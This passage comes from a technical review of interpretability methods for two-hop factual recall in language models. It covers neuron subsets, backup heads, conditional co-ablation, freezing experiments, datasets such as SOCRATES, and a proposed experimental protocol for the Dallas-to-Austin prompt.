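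### Twelve neurons in two-hop chains

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested whether a particular group of neurons is necessary for a two-hop answer. In one chain, the question is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar.

The study used only chains that the model answered correctly with a large enough margin. For each chain, it selected 12 MLP neurons with a strong effect at the last token. For each of the 4,096 subsets of these neurons, it replaced their activations with those from the first-hop question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer "flipped" if Simba's logit then exceeded Scar's.

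| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest group that flipped a chain | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped by two groups with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected groups mattered. But in 17 of the 28 flipped chains, the selected group was not the only set of neurons that could change the answer, because separate parts of it could each do so.

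The two groups were not backups for each other, since disrupting either one was enough to make the model lose its answer. This can happen when the neurons' effects simply add up. If the answer leads by 3.5 logits and replacing each neuron lowers that lead by 1, replacing any four will flip the answer, so 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four that can each flip it.

The margins fit this explanation. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. However, the researcher chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data.

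Adding up the single-neuron effects predicted the subset effects fairly well, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90. Knocking out a group did about a fifth less damage than the sum of its members' separate effects, whereas backups within the group would make the joint damage larger than the sum. But the selection favoured neurons that mattered individually, so it could have missed backups that do nothing until another neuron fails.

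Patching can also cause damage unrelated to the bridge. In the study, filling the same neurons with activations from a different two-hop question typically cut the answer's lead by 85 to 92 percent. Much of the original effect may therefore come from losing the right activations, whatever replaces them.

Zero ablation produced a clearer overcount in a separate test with one-hop questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27 percent. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the lead, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons for the task, but they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. On the Dallas prompt, zeroing such neurons could increase the apparent share of whichever route the experimenter had assigned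 them to.

The sample shows that the selected groups are not always unique, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent for Qwen (3 of 10 cases) and 47 to nearly 100 percent for Gemma (7 of 8). The models also had different sets of chains. On the seven chains that all three shared, separate groups existed in one, four and five cases, depending on the model. The study changed neurons only at the last token and did not separate the two routes, so it can't show which route a knockout undercounts.

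### Which route loses credit

An experimenter who ablates the bridge is probably more likely to undercount the compositional route than the direct route. The compositional route's early steps leave more layers that can repair the damage, and copies of the bridge can survive elsewhere in the model. Experimenters may also count the remaining score as direct recall, which gives the direct route credit that belongs to composition. Ablating the subject is more likely to lead an experimenter to overcount composition if they attribute the whole loss to it.

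In the table, "too small" and "too large" mean that the measured loss is smaller or larger than the ablated route's contribution in the intact model. Every entry in the third column is an inference.

| Source of error | Measured loss | Route likelier to be undercounted | What experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components restore part of the loss | Too small | Compositional, if its early steps receive more repair | Repair in one-hop recall |
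| The bridge survives at another position or layer | Too small | Compositional | Two-hop answers that survive cuts in attention, but not what produced them |
| Other layers can recall the same fact | Too small | Either | Alternative paths in one-hop recall, under intervention |
| The ablation damages the shared representation of the subject | Too large | Direct, if composition gets the whole loss | Damage to one-hop recall |
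| A memorised answer also relies on the bridge | Too large | Direct, if memorised recall counts as direct | Memorised answers to invented two-hop questions |
| Zero ablation removes a signal common to all prompts | Too large | Whichever route the experimenter did not ablate | One-hop questions about capitals |

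## Measurements that separate a route from interaction and repair

To correct a knockout for repair, an experimenter must first find the components that did the repairing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for them by ablating each attention head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. A head may be a backup if ablating it has a much larger effect the second time.

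### Ablating each component twice

Let S be the removed set, u the head under test and z the model's logits. The two effects of ablating u are

δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

and the head's score is the growth in size from the first to the second:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

The function E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. The subtraction removes a head's ordinary importance, so a head with the same effect both times scores zero.

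Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected until S is removed. In a version of their construction with invented numbers, a primary head adds 3 units towards the answer, a backup adds 3 only when the primary is missing, and an irrelevant head never affects the answer.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Backup | 3 |
| Irrelevant head | 3 |
| Primary | 3 |
| Primary and irrelevant head | 3 |
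| Primary and backup | 0 |

Removing either the backup or the irrelevant head from the intact model has no effect, so this test can't distinguish them. Gradients can't either, because a small change in the backup's activity makes no difference while the primary is working. The proof covers any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They removed the three name-mover heads and ranked the other 141 heads, hoping the eight documented backup heads would rank near the top. The AUC below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

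| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the removal disturbs the model. But a high AUC still allows errors at the top of the ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

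Ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93, and needs no ablation. The proof doesn't exclude this result, because the method compares heads with one another.

The losses from removing whole groups show how badly separate ablations can mislead. The intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate losses | Joint loss |
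|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together causes 1.9 times the sum of their separate losses. If we treat the two groups as two routes, the four scores are 2.57, 2.29, 2.27 and 1.27, which gives an INT of −0.72. Removing either group alone causes less than a quarter of the joint loss, as happens in the redundant case.

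These backups were already active in the intact model, where together they contributed 0.57 logits towards the right name, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them. After the removal they contributed 1.68. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The responses in the dose experiments were similar.

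The score can also miss a head that contributes to the repair by no longer opposing the answer. Such a head has a smaller effect after the removal, so its score is negative. In this experiment, the heads outside both groups went from −0.77 to +0.39 logits. That change of about 1.17 is slightly larger than the 1.11 gained by the documented backups.

To credit a route correctly, an experimenter should therefore also list the components whose direct logit contribution changes. Ranking heads by that change gave an AUC of 0.971, but it repeatedly selected a negative name mover as well. Gong and colleagues treat this as a fault because they want to find only backups. It is an advantage when measuring a route's contribution, because a negative head that suppresses the answer less also hides part of the loss.

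### Results on other models

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed four induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. Each method then chose ten more heads to remove. The table gives the damage from removing all fourteen heads, divided by the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random, averaged over six model families.

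| How the ten extra heads were chosen | Damage relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based score in the intact model (AtP*) | 6.86 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 6.70 |
| Ablation in the intact model | 4.20 |
| Next strongest induction heads | 3.75 |
| Activity similar to that of the removed heads | 2.63 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice on all eight models, but it had the highest value on only four, and on two of those its lead was under 1 percent. The average also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the value was 22.5. Without that model, the average falls to 3.55.

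Any important head can do well on this test, whether or not it compensates for a loss. Gong and colleagues tested the scores more directly in GPT-2 by comparing them with how much repair each head did. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 setups but averaged only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation can therefore suggest which components to examine, but its success with the name movers may not carry over to two-hop recall.

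### Treating one route as the removed set

On the Dallas prompt, S would contain the components that compute and carry the Texas signal. The candidates would be the later heads and MLPs and the parts of the direct route.

The method can't determine S. In the name-completion task, including only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced it to 0.74. If two-hop recall behaves similarly, leaving out part of the compositional route would harm the search less than mistakenly including part of the direct route.

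If the experimenter treats the whole direct route as one candidate and measures the logit difference instead of E, the growth in the route's effect is −INT, so the method gives no information beyond the four runs. The method's advantage comes from testing components one at a time, which can locate the interaction.

An increase in the effect of removing a component doesn't by itself show that the component has become more active. In the earlier additive model with 70 percent repair, removing the direct route has an effect of 0.6 when the compositional route is on and 4.1 when it is off, because the later components then have no signal to restore. This increase of 3.5 could make the direct route look like a backup, although the route writes 2 units in both cases.

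### Freezing later components

Freezing tests whether a suspected backup component performs the repair. The experimenter saves the component's output from the intact run, then ablates the route while holding the component at that saved output, so that it can't respond to the ablation.

Freezing every later component during an ablation leaves only the ablated component's direct effect on the logits. This measurement is useful for a head that writes to the answer, but not for a step that recalls Texas for other heads to use. Suppose such a step writes nothing directly to "Austin", later heads use its output to write 3 units, and the direct route writes 2, so the intact score is 5. Suppose also that a backup adds 2.1 when the Texas step is missing.

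| Frozen at intact values | Score without the Texas step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| All later components | 5 | 0 |
| The backup | 2 | 3 |
| The backup and a third of the second hop's output | 3 | 2 |

Only the third row gives the compositional route its 3 units. To get that result, we have to know which later components belong to the route and which repair it, but the same head might do both. Path patching can sometimes separate the two roles.

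Counterweights make the choice harder. In the earlier model, where the routes write 3 and 2 units and a counterweight subtracts 2, removing Texas lowers the total by 1 unit if the counterweight can adjust and by 3 if it is frozen. The 3-unit loss measures what the compositional route writes, and the 1-unit loss measures its net effect if the model always suppresses part of a strong Texas signal, so the experimenter should report both.

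Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, then froze different sets of eight heads and measured how much further the correct name's lead fell.

| Heads frozen at their intact outputs | Further loss |
|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 |
| Highest growth in conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
| Largest change in direct contribution | 1.62 |
| Activity most similar to the name movers | 1.97 |
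| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

The first row shows that the documented backups did some of the repair. Their direct contribution had grown by 1.11 logits, yet freezing them caused a loss of only 0.57, perhaps because other components compensated for the freeze. Gong and colleagues warn against reading these losses as shares of the total repair. The name movers had written 2.52 logits and removing them caused a loss of 0.28, so the gap was 2.24, more than any of these sets accounted for. Freezing only a short list of backups may still underestimate the ablated route's contribution.

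The divisors in the rescaling steps are easier to freeze because they don't belong to either route. Fixing them at their intact values raised the AUC of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.983, and the documented backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth. Rescaling therefore wasn't the main reason these heads mattered more after the removal.

### Making the routes favour different answers

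Both routes add to the logit for "Austin" on the Dallas prompt. An experimenter can separate their contributions by replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California and leaving Dallas in place. The compositional route then adds to the logit for "Sacramento", while the direct route still adds to the logit for "Austin". Both logits can be compared with the logit for a capital that neither route supports, such as "Albany".

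In the additive model with 70 percent repair, this swap lowers Austin's score from 5 to 4.1 and raises Sacramento's from 0 to 3. Sacramento's gain equals the compositional route's full contribution, provided that the repairing components support only Austin. Austin's loss is much smaller than that contribution because repair offsets most of it.

This doesn't always need an extra run. Noising the compositional route with activations from the Oakland prompt already inserts California, so the experimenter only has to record Sacramento's logit alongside Austin's. Recording only the Austin logit minus the Sacramento logit would give 1.1, without showing how much each logit changed.

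The Texas swaps by Lindsey and colleagues come close to this design. A swap meant to measure each route's share would insert California at its normal strength, without reversing the Texas signal, and let attention change.

The readings could still be misleading. The model might recall Sacramento from California more strongly than Austin from Texas, so the experimenter should also run the reverse swap and test many pairs of states. A backup that recomputes Texas from Dallas would support Austin and look like the direct route. Later components might also respond to the conflict, which ordinary prompts don't contain.

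*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* includes a useful control for leaks. The study replaced the bridge's representation in a small transformer with one of the same entity from a different fact. In case the answer had already reached the second relation's position, it also replaced the representation there with one from a question with a different answer. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have used the inserted bridge.

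A knowledge edit, such as making Houston the capital of Texas, could create a lasting disagreement between the routes. But the edit might also weaken the link between Dallas and Austin, or make Houston more likely on unrelated prompts, so both effects need checking. Writing "suppose Dallas is in California" in the prompt is simpler, but it names the bridge, which changes the task.

For some questions, skipping a relation changes the answer, so the answer alone can reveal the shortcut without an intervention. In the Mozart example from Yu and colleagues, a model that skips "mother's" gives Constanze instead of Leopold. This reveals only one kind of shortcut, because a memorised link from Mozart to Leopold would give the same answer as the compositional route.

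Lin and colleagues looked for the direct route with prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking where a novel "was born" instead of where its author was born. After fine-tuning on single facts, pretrained models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability, especially when they had also learned to answer the full question. Lin and colleagues see this as a direct association. But the model might fill in the missing "author" and still use the bridge. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to knock out the bridge on the shortened prompt as well.

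### Questions whose subject and answer rarely meet

Another approach is to choose questions for which the model had little opportunity to learn a direct route. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, SOCRATES, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They started with about 100,000 queries and discarded any whose subject and answer appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion, which left 7,232 queries.

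They also tried to exclude guesses by hiding the subject or the description of the bridge and dropping, for each model, the queries it still answered correctly. They then measured how often a model that knew both single facts got the two-hop answer right without writing out the bridge.

| Correct two-hop answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
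| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

These were the two best of 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Their low overall scores are mostly due to the mix of queries, since 6,975 of the 7,232 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it answered 92.8 percent of all queries correctly.

A similar dataset without these precautions gave scores about three times as high on average. We can't attribute the whole difference to the direct route, because the comparison also included guesses, as well as answers that stated the bridge entity.

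The Dallas question would almost certainly fail the SOCRATES filter because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older dataset that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country of birth, and in all 468 cases the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document. An experimenter who wants to keep asking about state capitals may need to replace Dallas with an obscure town or person.

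Keeping the subject and answer apart in training may not prevent a direct route from forming. Lin and colleagues trained small models on single facts and on repeating the name of each bridge entity, but never on two-hop questions. Even a one-layer model that adds up each token's effect on the logits learned to answer two-hop questions. Training had made each subject raise the logit of the final answer, and the model had no later step in which to use the bridge. The model failed when it wasn't trained to repeat the bridge names, and it became less accurate as the number of two-hop questions about each subject increased.

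### Training models on invented facts

Researchers can control what a model has seen by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned models on 693 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 of the chains, and the researchers tested the models on the other 243. The models learned the single facts, but their two-hop answers were no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. Storing the spouse facts in lower layers and the birthplace facts in higher ones did not help.

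Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. But such a document also makes the final answer predictable from the subject, so the model may have answered without composing the facts.

The study's best evidence for composition came from combining an invented fact with a natural one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the first facts and about 65 percent of the second, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. If a correct two-hop answer requires the second fact, the model succeeded on roughly three in ten questions for which it could recall both facts.

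The researchers consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, since no text linked the invented people to the final answers. The one-layer model leaves some doubt, because learning the first fact might itself create a direct association. Testing whether the answers depend on the bridge inside the fine-tuned model would help settle this.

Two studies suggest that composition also depends on how models encounter facts during training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, small transformers learned each fact individually but saw only some of them in two-hop questions. They could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training, even when the first had not. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance.

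In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For one group of people, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. They tried nine formats and then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of this group. The table gives results for the small GPT-2 model on people whose questions were not used in fine-tuning.

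| Format of the added training text | Two-hop accuracy, group with combined facts | Two-hop accuracy, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that give the friend's name | 2% | 2% |
| Both, in sentences and structured data | 76% | 1% |

In the best format, the model still got 82 percent of single facts right for the second group, so missing facts can't explain its failure on two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations about particular people from the added text instead of a general ability to compose facts. If so, even the 76 percent may partly reflect a direct route.

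The friends of people in the second group also came from that group, so the experiment can't show whether composition failed because the subject was missing from the combined text or because the bridge was. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests that the second hop was the problem, since composition could still succeed in that paper when the first facts were new.

### What these designs can tell us about models with both routes

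A success rate on questions without an obvious direct route measures how often composition works by itself, usually on other questions or in another model, so it can't be used as the compositional route's share on the Dallas prompt. A strong direct association may also change how much the model composes. When Yang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on text that mentioned subjects and answers together, the bridge signal weakened.

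SOCRATES queries with a country as the bridge are useful for checking a knockout because the direct route should contribute little to the answer. Removing the bridge should therefore reduce the answer's score to about its level on the corrupted prompt. If 30 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts remains, the knockout may be incomplete, later components may be compensating for it, or there may be a direct route after all. The same knockout could have the same fault on the Dallas prompt, although the size of the error might differ.

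For a stronger check, researchers could train one model on two-hop chains of invented facts and add documents that link the subject directly to the answer for only half of the chains. Comparing knockout losses between the halves would show how adding a direct route changes the bridge's apparent contribution.

### A protocol for the Dallas prompt

The methods compensate for some of one another's weaknesses, so an experimenter could combine them as follows.

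1. **Choose the prompts and scores.** Pair Dallas with Oakland and repeat the experiment with many other pairs of cities. Keep cases where the model knows both single facts. Record the logits of Austin, Sacramento, Houston and Texas relative to Albany, and keep the results for each prompt separate.
2. **Check the knockouts.** Remove the bridge from every position and layer where it could survive, and test this knockout on questions with little direct association. After knocking out the direct route, confirm that inserting Texas still leads the model to Austin.
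3. **Run all four combinations of the routes.** Let attention patterns change but fix the rescaling divisors. Record where the later heads attend and what each component writes.
4. **Find the components that respond.** Remove each route in turn, then ablate later components one at a time. List those whose effect grows and those whose direct contribution changes.
5. **Freeze those components and repeat the four runs.** Use different prompts from those in step 4, so that chance results don't determine both the choice and the test. Freeze random components of the same number as a control.
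6. **Weaken the Texas signal in steps.** Do this with the direct route on and again with it off, to distinguish gradual responses from sudden ones.
7. **Compare Austin with Sacramento.** Use the run in which California replaces Texas and the direct route is still on.

The following table gives the results seven hypotheses would predict, using invented numbers. Each list gives Austin's four scores with both routes on, only the compositional route on, only the direct route on, and neither on, in that order. The last column gives Sacramento's score when California replaces Texas.

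| Hypothesis | Four scores | What changes when Texas is removed | Scores with the responding part frozen | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The routes add, without repair | 5, 3, 2, 0 | Only the compositional route | No responding part | 3 |
| The routes add, and later components repair | 5, 4.4, 4.1, 0 | Later components write 2.1 more | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 3 |
| Both routes feed a unit that levels off | 5, 4.4, 4.1, 0 | The unit writes 0.9 less | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.4 |
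| A unit needs both routes | 2, 0, 0, 0 | The unit stops writing | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Texas draws attention to "Dallas" | 6, 3, 1, 0 | The direct route writes 1 instead of 3 | 6, 3, 3, 0 | 3 |
| The direct route acts only without Texas | 3, 3, 2, 0 | The direct route writes 2 instead of 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| A counterweight opposes the bridge's answer | 3, 1, 2, 0 | The counterweight stops subtracting 2 | 3, 1, 0, −2 | 1 |

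The second and third hypotheses have identical scores before freezing. Freezing the backups in the second reveals contributions of 3 and 2. Freezing the shared unit in the third removes every difference between runs. Removing Texas causes the same loss under the last two hypotheses, but removing the direct route causes a loss only in the counterweight model.

The choice of replacement activation can hide gating. If any state's name draws attention to "Dallas", the direct route still writes 3 units when California replaces Texas. The fifth row's scores would then be 6, 3, 3 and 0, which look additive. To detect the gating, the experimenter has to repeat the runs with an activation that carries no state, such as one from a prompt about an object.
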